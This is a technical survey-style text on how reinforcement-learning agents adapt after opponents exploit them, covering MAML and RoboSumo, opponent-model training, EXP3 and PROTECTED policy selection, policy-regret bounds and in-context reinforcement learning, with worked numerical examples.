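| Gradient at θ′ | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Bracket, 1 + αJ″ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Contribution to the outer gradient | −0.16 | 1.28 |

The contributions add up to 1.12, so an outer step with β = 0.5 moves the starting weight to 1.56. The total reward after adapting rises from −1.36 to −0.86. Ordinary training on both opponents would have followed the sum of the first gradients, −2, and lowered the weight. One inner step corrects most of the error against A, so starting closer to B increases the total reward after adapting.

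Repeated outer updates settle at 2.4, while ordinary training settles at 0.6. Learning works better from 2.4, but the total reward before any adaptation is lower there, at −11.7 compared with −3.6 at 0.6. A meta-trained agent may therefore do badly in its first games, even against harmless opponents.

First-order MAML needs less computation because it leaves out the bracket. In this example it settles at 1.5, between the two. In an image-classification test, Finn and colleagues found that it was nearly as accurate as the full method and sped up the network computation by about 33%.

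They also tested MAML on simulated robots that had to run in a new direction or at a new speed. The robots performed well after two or three updates of 20 or 40 episodes each, or 40 to 120 episodes in all. Robots that had trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way adapted much more slowly, and sometimes did worse than robots starting from random weights. But the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in speed or direction.

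### Preparing for the opponent's next version

An opponent that is also learning may have changed by the time the agent has adapted to it. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of successive opponents. The agent collects games against opponent i, updates its weights, and receives its score against opponent i + 1:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\left[J_{i+1}(\phi)\right], \qquad \phi = \theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta).$$

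This rewards updates that prepare the agent for how the opponent is likely to change. The agent takes three inner steps, and the outer update adjusts both the starting weights θ and the size of each step. Every adaptation starts from θ, because training tended to diverge when each update continued from the previous one.

The outer gradient also has a term that Finn and colleagues had left out. If τ₁, …, τ_K are the games that the agent learned from and τ is a later game with the adapted policy, the gradient is

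$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\phi(\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_k)\right)\right].$$

The first part improves the adapted policy. The sum makes the starting policy more likely to play games that lead to a good update, so the agent can learn to gather useful information.

During training, the agent plays one set of games with its starting policy to calculate the update and another with its adapted policy to test it. A deployed agent can't afford the first set. It plays every game with its latest adapted policy and has to learn from those games, although the update assumes games played with θ. Al-Shedivat and colleagues correct for the difference by weighting each game:

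$$\phi_i = \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_k)}{\pi_{\phi_{i-1}}(\tau_k)}\; g(\tau_k),$$

where g(τ_k) is the gradient estimated from game k. A game that the starting policy was half as likely to produce counts half as much. Weights for whole games can vary wildly, which is why PPO avoids them. To reduce the noise, the sumo agents described below stored 75 past episodes and reused them.

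In the first test, which had no opponent, a six-legged robot had to keep walking while two of its legs gradually lost power over seven episodes. It trained with 12 of the 15 possible pairs of failing legs and was tested on the other three. In the first episode, the meta-trained robot earned less reward than the robots it was compared with, as the one-weight example would suggest. By the sixth and seventh, it did much better. Continuing ordinary PPO training during the test did not help, and sometimes made the robot worse.

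### RoboSumo

For the competitive test, Al-Shedivat and colleagues built RoboSumo, a simulated sumo contest between robots with four legs (ants), six (bugs) and eight (spiders). A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making its body touch the ground. At first, bugs beat spiders 90% of the time, so they made the ants and spiders heavier until every pairing was about even.

The robots play iterated adaptation games, in which two robots meet for many rounds and may both update their policies between rounds. Each round consists of one or more episodes of 500 time steps. In the main experiment, the researchers fixed the opponent's changes in advance so that every method faced the same challenge. They trained each opponent through self-play, saved its successive versions, and brought in the next version after every round. Each new version had 90 more episodes of self-play than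 the last, while the agent had only 3 episodes per round to adapt. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated it 100 times.

The agents had trained against saved versions of other ants, bugs and spiders, so the test opponents were new to them. The comparison included agents that did not adapt, agents that continued PPO training, and agents using RL², which adapts through a network's memory. The table gives win rates over the last 25 rounds, after the agents had played 225 episodes.

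| Agent and opponent | RL² | Continued PPO | Meta-learned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant against ant | 24.9% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Ant against bug | 21.0% | 15.6% | 34.6% |
| Ant against spider | 24.8% | 27.6% | 35.1% |
| Bug against ant | 33.5% | 26.6% | 39.5% |
| Bug against bug | 28.6% | 21.2% | 43.7% |
| Bug against spider | 45.8% | 42.6% | 52.0% |
| Spider against ant | 40.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% |
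| Spider against bug | 38.4% | 43.9% | 48.4% |
| Spider against spider | 33.9% | 42.2% | 46.7% |

Agents with meta-learned updates did best in eight of the nine pairings, but won more than half their games in only one. Their win rate averaged 43%, compared with 33% for continued PPO and 32% for RL². The margins of error run from about 4 to 14 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single pairing's result. The meta-learners' results usually improved during a match, while the other agents' results often worsened as their opponents improved.

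The meta-learners' advantage also depended on having few games. With more than 50 episodes per round (over 5,000 in a 100-round match), agents that kept training with PPO learned to compete with the new opponents. The meta-learners did about as well with 3 episodes per round as with 90, because they always took three steps from the same starting point, regardless of how much data they had. An exploited agent might therefore use a meta-learned update first and switch to ordinary training if the attack continues.

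RoboSumo also rewarded agents throughout each episode for moving towards the opponent, hitting it and staying near the centre of the ring, and they could use this reward to adapt during the test. Al-Shedivat and colleagues think their method is unlikely to work when rewards are rare, as they would be for an agent that learns only at the end of each game that it has lost.

In the population experiment, both sides adapted. The researchers ran 1,000 matches between random pairs from a pool of 105 agents with different bodies, networks, adaptation methods and amounts of training. They rated the agents with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings. The two best agents were meta-learners, rated 31.7 and 30.8, and the best agent that used continued PPO was rated 29.1. The type of network mattered more than the method of adaptation. Both leaders used recurrent networks, which carry information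 from one time step to the next. A recurrent agent that did not update its weights scored 28.4, while the best meta-learner without a recurrent network scored 23.4.

The researchers then made ten copies of each agent and, over ten generations, removed the losers of each set of matches and duplicated the winners. Meta-learners came to dominate the population. This is the better evidence that the method works against opponents that adapt, but none of the agents had trained to find one particular rival's weaknesses.

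### When the next opponent is unlike the last

Training on successive opponents assumes that games against one opponent contain information about the next. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested how gradually opponents must change by training a meta-learning ant against an opponent that took between 1 and 10 self-play updates at each stage. The ant reached a non-negative reward by the end of training only when the opponent took four or fewer updates per stage. In OpenAI's summary, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues add the condition that a new environment must not "diverge too wildly from previous ones".

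A newly discovered exploit is likely to violate that condition. An attacker who has practised on a private copy of the agent uses a finished strategy, so the agent never faces the intermediate versions. The strategy may also be unlike anything the agent faced in training, as when the runner in You Shall Not Pass faced a fallen blocker.

Adapting can even lower the reward. Suppose the agent in the one-weight example has finished meta-training with a weight of 2.4 and meets opponent C, for which J_C(θ) = −6(θ − 2)². The best weight, 2, lies between those for A and B, but the reward falls more steeply on either side than it does for A or B. The gradient at 2.4 is −4.8, so the usual step size, which suited the training opponents, overshoots and moves the weight to 1.44. The reward drops from −0.96 to −1.88. A step a quarter as large would have raised it to −0.15.

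A simple bound makes the dependence on the training opponents explicit. Let W be the agent's win rate after adapting to a given opponent, p the mix of opponents in training, and q the mix after release. Then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_q[W] - \mathbb{E}_p[W]\,\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(p, q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of opponents. If 10% of games after release involve an exploit that never appeared in training, and the other opponents are unchanged, the average win rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. If every game involves the exploit, the distance is 1 and the bound permits any result. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives related bounds for reinforcement learning, including one gradient-based method.

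Meta-learning might still work against a new exploit if the repair resembles changes the policy practised in meta-training. The runner could already beat the adversary when it did not see the adversary's position. Meta-training against opponents with misleading movements might have made it easy for the runner to rely less on an opponent's position. The ring attack on Go programs is a harder case, because a small change in emphasis would not teach KataGo the general rule it lacked.

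Developers can also add exploits to the training set. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) meta-trains the update rule in a game about collecting coins. Three further rounds of training then add exploiters trained against the current rule, and these exploiters make up 30% of the training opponents. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes a version of MAML for drones in which each task is a different strength of attack. This prepares the agent for stronger or weaker forms of known attacks. A proper test of adaptation to unknown attacks would exclude a whole class of exploit from training. For instance, developers could meta-train the runner against adversaries that make it fall without contact, then count the games it needs to recover from an adversary that trips it.

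RoboSumo's main experiment also left out the opponent's reaction to the agent. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call the setup "contrived" because the opponent's updates came from self-play and did not depend on how the agent had played. They give an example in which ignoring this dependence makes meta-training counterproductive. The agent chooses a number x and the opponent a number y. The agent's reward is xy and the opponent's is −xy. If y starts at 1 and each side takes one gradient step of size 0.1, the agent's reward becomes

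$$(x + 0.1)(1 - 0.1x).$$

The best starting choice is x = 4.95, which earns 2.55. An agent that treats the second factor as beyond its control keeps raising x while that factor is positive, and stops at x = 10, where its reward is zero.

Kim and colleagues add a term to the outer gradient that accounts for the agent's influence on the opponent's learning. Calculating this term requires the opponent's weights, or a model of them, during meta-training. Developers have those weights for their own practice opponents, but they would have to guess how a real attacker learns.

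### Adapting without becoming easier to exploit

In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) assume that nobody can know the distribution of future opponents in a competitive setting. Their method builds a model of the new opponent from a few games and has the agent practise against that model, rather than relying on meta-learned starting weights.

In their two tests, one agent controls part of a simulated robot's body and tries to move the robot forward, while an opponent controls the rest and tries to move it backward. The researchers trained five policies for each side, then trained an exploiter against the agent's policies. The agent first learned from games against the exploiter during the test, when it received 10 recorded episodes. A second exploiter trained against the agent as it changed, to check whether the repair was creating new weaknesses.

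The opponent model must reproduce the exploiter's recorded actions, stay close to the behaviour of the five normal opponents, and keep learning to beat the agent. Shen and How scored the results on a scale set by two reference methods: training against the exploiter itself and training against only the normal opponents.

| Practice opponent | Adaptation, swimmer / ant | Robustness, swimmer / ant |
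|---|---|---|
| The exploiter itself | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| The normal opponents | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Model without the link to normal opponents | 0.67 / 0.76 | −0.92 / −0.60 |
| Full model | 0.50 / 0.60 | 1.01 / 0.79 |

Without the link to normal opponents, the agent adapted well to the first exploiter but became easy for the second to exploit. The full model adapted less well to the first exploiter but kept most or all of the robustness. A developer who tested only against the first exploiter would have chosen the version without the link, even though it was more dangerous.

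These figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because Shen and How chose the balance between the model's three aims by looking at the results against both exploiters. The method needs few live games but a lot of computation. After the 10 episodes, the agent practised in simulation for at least 10 million time steps. The method also needs an accurate simulator and a record of the opponent's actions, so it suits a robot better than an agent whose environment nobody can reproduce.

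### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in recent tests

Recent studies support using MAML when new tasks resemble the training tasks. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) used first-order MAML to train a simulated car to merge into a lane with eight other vehicles, whose aggressiveness varied from task to task. Within about 10 gradient steps on each of three test tasks, the policy matched one trained specifically for that task. After adapting, it had no collisions in 5,000 random scenarios, while a policy pretrained on a different task had six. However, the test drivers came from the same family as the training drivers, and none was trying to cause a crash.

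The results are weaker when the tasks require different skills. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, Atamuradov (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on eight tasks and tested it on five others. The arm's success rate was 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on the new ones. As training continued, the arm kept improving on the training tasks, but its performance on the new ones levelled off and then fell slightly. After learning to open a door, it closed one 42% of the time, but it never managed to pull a lever or place an object on a shelf.

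Atamuradov attributes the successful transfer to similarity between tasks, but similarity can be hard to judge in advance. The arm had learned to close a drawer 55% of the time but opened one only 4% of the time. A developer might similarly misjudge which exploits resemble the ones in training.

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites almost 100% success for MAML on tasks from the same collection, so the low scores may partly reflect Atamuradov's small network and short training. But on some tasks outside the training distribution, the survey reports scores of about −500 for MAML and about −100 for memory-based methods. In a simple navigation test, *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) found that a meta-trained policy failed to generalise when its training tasks did not cover the target. One explanation, from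 *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025), is that the features a network learns from its training tasks stop being useful when the tasks change.

In one encouraging exception, *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method, MetaSTAR, performed well within the first episode on tasks outside its training distribution. MetaSTAR infers the kind of task it faces from recent experience and trains in a learned model of the environment. However, this result shows adaptation to shifted tasks, not to an opponent that had searched for MetaSTAR's weaknesses.

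The clearest recent comparison comes from network security. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained programs to break into a simulated company network and steal data. They trained the programs on five versions of the network and tested them on a sixth that differed only in its machines' addresses. Before the test, the MAML agent could play 150 episodes on the new network and update its weights three times. Of the other agents in the table, only Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, could also change its weights.

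| Agent | Success on the unseen network |
|---|---|
| Language model with written instructions | 95% |
| Conceptual Q-learning | 65.5% |
| MAML | 40% |
| Random actions | 6% |
| Deep Q-learning, better of two versions | 3% |
| Reptile | 2.8% |

MAML's win rate in evaluation rose from 10–15% early in training to 35–42% by the end, so meta-training helped. MAML also did far better than deep Q-learning, which received the same 12 numbers describing each possible action. That comparison slightly favours MAML because it trained for 100,000 episodes, while deep Q-learning trained for 5,000.

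Conceptual Q-learning beat MAML without any learning on the new network, though it had first trained for 331,000 episodes. It describes each machine by features such as whether the attacker controls it and which services it runs, instead of by its address, so its inputs barely change when the addresses do. The designers could build this in because they knew the addresses would change, but someone defending an agent with an undiscovered weakness does not know which details an attacker will use.

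## Switching among policies prepared in advance

A meta-learned agent still changes its weights after an exploit, and the change can make it worse. A simpler approach is for the developer to train several policies before release and store them with the agent, which then learns only which one to use. The agent estimates a handful of numbers instead of adjusting millions of weights.

For example, the runner from You Shall Not Pass could keep both its original policy and the masked one, which ignores the opponent's position, and use whichever worked better against the current opponent.

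| Runner's policy | Wins against the adversary | Wins against the normal blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 53% |
| Masked | 99% | 22% |

Poker researchers used this idea early. According to *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022), Bard and colleagues used a database of over 8.4 million hands to compute several strategies, each designed to exploit a particular player in the database. A selection algorithm chose among them during a match. The program did well even against players who were not in the database. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) calls this approach implicit modelling. Each stored policy suits a certain kind of opponent, so an agent can adapt by finding the right policy, without predicting the opponent's moves.

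### The EXP3 algorithm

Choosing among stored policies is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. After each game, the agent knows how the policy it used performed, but not how the others would have done. In the adversarial version, an opponent decides before each game how well every policy will do in that game.

The standard algorithm for this version is EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives the following form. Suppose the agent has K policies, and count a lost game as 1 and a won game as 0.

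1. Draw a policy at random. At first each has probability 1/K.
2. Play one game with it.
3. Divide the loss by the probability of drawing that policy, and add the result to the policy's running total, L. The other totals stay the same.
4. Recalculate every policy's probability from the totals, then return to the first step:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\eta L_j}}.$$

The learning rate η controls how strongly each loss counts. The division in the third step corrects for the agent using some policies less often than others. If the agent draws a policy a quarter of the time, it observes only a quarter of that policy's losses, so each one counts four times. On average, each policy's total therefore matches the losses it would have had if the agent had used it in every game.

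For four policies and a match of 100 games, the recommended learning rate is 0.083. Suppose the agent draws the third policy in the first game and loses. The estimated loss is 1/0.25 = 4, so the policy's weight falls from 1 to e^(−0.083 × 4), or 0.717, while the others stay at 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.717, gives the new probabilities. The third policy drops from 25% to 19.3%, and each of the others rises to 26.9%. If the agent had won, the probabilities would have stayed the same. Because a single defeat changes the probabilities only modestly, the agent won't abandon a good policy after one unlucky game, but it also takes longer to reject a bad one.

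### How many losses the guarantee allows

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that, after T games, EXP3's expected regret, meaning its extra losses compared with the best single policy, is at most

$$\frac{\eta T K}{2} + \frac{\ln K}{\eta}.$$

The first term grows with η because a high learning rate makes the agent overreact to chance results. The second shrinks as η grows because a low rate makes the agent slow to abandon bad policies. Setting η to √(2 ln K / (TK)) makes the terms equal and gives the smallest total, √(2TK ln K).

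With four policies, this bound is about 33 extra losses in the first 100 games and 105 in the first 1,000. Suppose that three of the policies win 14% of their games against an attacker, as the exploited runner did, and the fourth wins 53%. For these win rates, the table compares the bound with the extra losses of an agent that always plays one of the bad policies and of one that always picks a policy at random.

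| Games | EXP3, at most | Never switching | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 390 | 293 |
| 10,000 | 333 | 3,900 | 2,925 |

For about the first 130 games, the guaranteed result is no better than that of picking at random, so the guarantee is of little use when quick recovery matters most. After 10,000 games, the average excess is at most about 3% of a game, and switching is clearly worthwhile by then.

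EXP3 may do much better than this in practice, because the bound holds even against the worst possible opponent. But a better algorithm could not improve the worst case much, since Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that the bound is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The bound also assumes that the agent knows in advance how long the match will last. Without that knowledge, the bound rises by a factor of √2, to 149 games in the first 1,000.

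These figures are averages over many matches, and a single match can go far worse. If EXP3 rarely draws a policy, each loss with it adds a very large number to that policy's total, so the totals can be badly wrong. A modified version called Exp3.P limits this problem, but in a single match of 1,000 games it guarantees only that, with 95% confidence, there will be at most 682 extra losses.

A larger collection weakens the guarantee further. With 16 policies, EXP3's bound for 1,000 games is 298 extra losses, and with 100 policies it is 960, which is almost no guarantee. A developer therefore can't prepare for unknown exploits by storing every policy that might help.

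### Why the choice must be random

A runner with both policies might follow a simple rule, such as switching after every loss. An attacker who knew the rule could lie down whenever the original policy was due and stand up whenever the masked one was. The runner would then win 14% of its games with the original policy and 22% with the masked one. If it instead picked a policy at random for each game, with a 66% chance of picking the original, it would win about 43% of its games whether the attacker lay down or stood.

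The same problem affects every predictable rule for choosing a policy. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi consider an opponent that predicts the agent's next choice and makes it lose. If the agent is about to choose the first policy, the opponent lets only the second one win. Otherwise, the opponent lets only the first one win. The agent loses all T games. Since either the first or the second policy would have won each game, one of them would have won at least half. The agent's regret is therefore at least T/2, however the rule uses past results.

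Randomness helps even if the attacker knows the algorithm. According to *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), the attacker may know how the player chooses but must fix the losses before the random draw. An attacker who recognises the chosen policy during a game and changes tactics does not break the guarantee, because the plan for responding to each policy counts as a choice made before the draw. However, the guarantee is relative to the best stored policy, which is a poor standard of comparison if the attacker's plan beats them all.

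A predictable rule is good enough against an attacker who never changes. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (2016) describes a game program that scores each stored policy and always plays the highest-scoring one. The score is the policy's win rate plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the program has used it, so the program also tries policies it has little data on.

### Building a small set of policies

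*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines EXP3 with a way of deciding which policies to store. The method, PROTECTED, defends against an attacker who tampers with what the agent observes. At each time step, the attacker sees the true state and shows the agent a slightly altered one. The adversaries in the robot games and in Go could not do this, but here each alteration is limited to a known size. EXP3 selects among the stored policies using only the total reward from each episode, so this step would work the same way against an opponent with a body.

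Liu and colleagues first proved that no algorithm can always adapt efficiently by searching among all possible policies. Their example works like a combination lock. At each of H time steps, one of two actions is right, and a single wrong action leads to failure. The attacker hides the state, so the agent learns only at the end of an episode whether it made a mistake. Only one of the 2^H possible sequences of actions succeeds. With 20 steps, there are about a million sequences, and the agent may have to try a large fraction of them. Liu and colleagues note that the result may not apply to a robot if the attacker can alter observations only slightly and similar states lead to similar outcomes.

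PROTECTED therefore searches only a small set of stored policies. This adds a second source of loss, because the best policy for a given attack may not be in the set. Let J(π, ν) be the expected reward of policy π against attacker ν, Π the set of all policies, and Π̃ the stored set. The gap between them is the most that an agent could lose by being limited to the stored set:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \max_{\nu}\left(\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi,\nu) - \max_{\pi \in \tilde\Pi} J(\pi,\nu)\right).$$

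If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, the average regret per episode compared with all policies is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{T}} + \mathrm{Gap}.$$

Adding policies can reduce the gap, but it makes the first term larger, so the aim is to store only useful policies. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if a random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose one policy earns 10 against the first of two attackers and 0 against the second, while another earns 0 and 10. Choosing between them by a coin toss earns an average of 5 against either attacker. A third policy that earns 4 against both is dominated, and storing it would only slow the selection. One that earns 6 against both is worth storing, because it is the best choice if the attackers take turns.

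PROTECTED builds the set one policy at a time. Given policies π¹ to πᵏ, it looks for the new policy with the largest advantage over the best mixture ω of them:

$$\pi^{k+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\omega}\; \max_{\nu}\, \left( J(\pi,\nu) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \omega}[J(\pi',\nu)] \right).$$

In practice, the algorithm trains a new policy and an attacker together. It finds the stored policy that does best against the current attacker, then adjusts the attacker to increase the new policy's lead over that stored policy. It then trains the new policy against this attacker with PPO and repeats the cycle. This moves the attacker towards attacks where the stored policies leave the most room for improvement, rather than those that do the most damage.

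Liu and colleagues prove that, for any δ above zero, an exact version of this search would stop after a finite number of policies with a gap of at most δ. If the best new policy is unique at every stage, a search that continues until the gap is zero finds at most one more policy than the smallest set that closes the gap. But that smallest set can be very large. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4. With ten time steps (H = 10), that means 1,024 policies. Experiments have to show whether a realistic task needs that many.

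### Tests on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested PROTECTED on four simulated robots, with five stored policies for each. Training all five took 15 million time steps for the four-legged Ant and 7.5 million for each of the other three robots. They compared PROTECTED with three methods that each train a single robust policy, of which WocaR-PPO was generally the strongest.

Without an attack, PROTECTED earned more than all three rivals on every robot. The largest difference was on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, where it earned 6,319 points per episode and the best rival earned 4,178. It also came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of robot and attack. The table gives average rewards under the strongest attack, PA-AD. The researchers also let EXP3 choose among the three rival policies to find out how much switching alone contributed.

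| Robot | WocaR-PPO alone | EXP3 with the three rivals | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,579 | 2,627 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 3,158 | 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 4,269 | 4,328 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 3,246 | 4,312 |

Switching among the rival policies added little, except on Walker2d, so most of PROTECTED's advantage came from the policies in its set. In a separate test, three policies were enough to beat the rivals on every robot, so these tasks did not need the huge sets the theory allows for.

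The Walker2d result is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives PROTECTED's typical reward under the same attack as 4,239, the same figure it gives for WocaR-PPO's best training run, so this may be a copying error. The case for PROTECTED is also weaker on Hopper and Halfcheetah when only the best of each method's 21 runs are compared. WocaR-PPO's best run beat PROTECTED's by 3,284 to 3,057 on Hopper, and narrowly on Halfcheetah. On those robots, PROTECTED's advantage may be that it produces good policies more reliably. Liu and colleagues suggest that training each new policy to differ from the earlier ones helps avoid poor local solutions.

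They also tested attacks that came and went, using the Ant. In one test, the attacker alternated between PA-AD and no attack, with periods ranging from 1,000 down to 100. In the other, the attack could switch on or off every 50 rounds, with a probability between 20% and 80%. PROTECTED's average reward stayed above that of the two rival methods in every test, and its probabilities shifted as the attack started and stopped. But the attacker followed a schedule and did not react to the agent's choices. EXP3's guarantee is also weak here, because it compares the agent with one fixed policy, while the best response to such an attacker is to switch policies too. The guarantee for a variant called EXP3.S compares the agent with a player who may change policy a limited number of times.

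The agent needed up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy against fixed attackers. An agent that met its attacker ten times a day would take 80 days to play that many. Even after 800 episodes with five policies, the theoretical bound allows an average shortfall of 20% of the maximum reward, in addition to the gap. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, consider so many trial episodes impractical for a self-driving car. They also point out that PROTECTED waits until the end of an episode to adjust, although the agent receives new observations at every time step. Their method estimates the true state from the altered observations and uses that estimate to choose each action.

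### When no stored policy works

Regret compares an agent with the best of its stored policies, so an agent can have almost no regret and still lose nearly every game if all of those policies lose to the opponent. Suppose a developer had stored KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024 and used EXP3 to choose between them. The adversary that built an oblong ring beat both networks, so EXP3 could at best have found the one that lost less often.

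The gap is meant to capture this failure, but people can't calculate it for attacks they haven't imagined. PROTECTED deals with a known type of attack, in which the attacker shifts each observation by a limited amount, but an opponent in Go or robot soccer can combine legal actions in ways that no training attacker has tried. Population training can produce more varied policies, although policies that learn from similar opponents may share a weakness.

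A monitor can detect the problem by tracking the agent's win rate as well as its regret. If the win rate stays low after the agent has tried every stored policy many times, the developer has to train a new one. The developer can then add this policy to the set so that it is available if the exploit returns.

### Opponents who react to the choice

EXP3's guarantee can also hold while a reacting opponent does serious damage. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who copies EXP3's calculations and sets each policy's loss equal to its current probability. Any policy the agent begins to favour therefore becomes worse, and the probabilities approach equality. With four policies, the agent loses about a quarter of a point per game, or 250 points in 1,000 games. Its regret is small because all four policies have nearly the same losses. But if the agent had used a single policy throughout, the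 opponent would have kept lowering that policy's probability and therefore its loss, so the average loss per game would have approached zero.

Policy regret reveals this damage because it takes the opponent's reaction into account. Arora and colleagues also point out that an algorithm could keep its ordinary regret low without learning to play well, by provoking the opponent into making every policy equally bad.

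Although no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, Arora and colleagues offer a simple remedy for one who remembers only the last m games. The agent plays the same policy for a batch of games, updates EXP3 once with the average result, and then draws again. After the first m games of a batch, the opponent has forgotten the earlier policies and responds as if the agent had always used the current one. For EXP3, this keeps policy regret below roughly

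$$(m+1)\,(7K \ln K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

With four policies and an opponent who remembers one game, the bound is 677 lost games out of 1,000, which is close to useless. Over a million games, with batches of about 30 games, it falls to about 7% of the total. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) cites a later proof that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) growth in this setting. The batches also make the agent more predictable. Policy regret does not count this against the agent, because the single policy used for comparison is just as predictable, but the agent could still lose games because of it.

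An opponent who responds only to the agent's current policy, always by the same rule, is easier to handle. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that the agent can then treat each stored policy as one arm of an ordinary bandit, and its policy regret grows only as √T. Some real opponents behave this way, but an attacker who is still learning does not.

### Why long games are harder

A small stored set also avoids a more basic difficulty with games that last many time steps. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) proved in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that an agent not limited to a prepared set can need exponentially many episodes to learn to match the best fixed policy in hindsight, even if it sees every action its opponent takes. In their example, regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first 2^H episodes, where H is the length of an episode.

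The opponent in this example never changes its policy, but its actions depend on everything that has happened in the episode, so it can act as a hidden part of the environment. The agent sees the opponent's actions but not the rule behind them, so it may face the same kind of combination lock as before. An opponent that picks at random from only H simpler policies can be nearly as difficult.

The problem becomes easier if the opponent reveals its full policy after each episode. The agent can then calculate how every candidate policy would have done, including those it did not use. With K candidate policies, the resulting bound grows with √(ln K) instead of √(K ln K). For 100 policies, that factor is about 2 instead of 21. An exploited agent rarely gets this information, though a good model of the attacker might supply some of it. Liu, Wang and Jin also prove that the calculations can remain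 intractable even when the agent knows the game and the opponent chooses from a small, known set of policies.

Later researchers have looked for conditions that make learning possible. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that in long games it is not enough to limit the opponent's memory or require it to follow an unchanging rule. If the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, a learner can keep policy regret to √T growth. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this result to games with hidden information and proves that no algorithm can achieve slower growth. Arora's algorithm uses one policy for a long stretch of games, but drops it early if the results contradict the algorithm's model of the opponent.

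An attacker may well violate the condition that similar policies receive similar responses. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a player who slightly favours rock is to play paper every time. If the player shifts slightly and now favours scissors, the best reply is to play rock every time. Arora's condition rules out such sudden changes, so the result does not cover an attacker who always plays the best reply.

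Other researchers have used a lower standard of comparison, requiring the agent to match only the result that an equilibrium player could guarantee rather than that of the best policy in hindsight. Liu, Wang and Jin illustrate the difference with an opponent who plays rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second. Always playing paper would win half the games and draw the rest. Equilibrium play would only break even on average, but that may be enough for an agent that is being exploited.

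This weaker goal is achievable even if the agent can't see the opponent's actions. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced a stricter form of it, which becomes ordinary regret when the opponent's policy is fixed, and gave a bound that grows with the number of times the opponent switches policy. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) removed that dependence. For T episodes of H steps, in a game with S states and A actions, its bound is, apart from constants and logarithms,

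$$H^{3/2}\, S\, \sqrt{A\,T}.$$

The bound on the average shortfall holds against any opponent, however it changes, but it shrinks too slowly to guarantee fast recovery. In a small game with 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, it drops to a tenth of the maximum reward only after about 40 million episodes.

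## Adapting through memory while the weights stay fixed

An agent that switches among stored policies remembers little more than how often each one has lost. A neural network can learn much more from recent games if its input includes its past actions and the rewards that followed. Its weights stay fixed, but its choices change because its input has changed.

Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define it for an agent facing a task whose rules it does not know. The agent's context is a list of the states, actions and rewards so far:

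$$C_t = \big((s_0, a_0, r_0), \ldots, (s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big).$$

The agent draws its next action from π_θ(a_t | s_t, C_t), then adds the latest state, action and reward to its context C_t. The weights θ never change. The agent aims to earn as much reward as possible on tasks it was not trained on. It is expected to do better as relevant information accumulates in its context, which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls in-context improvement.

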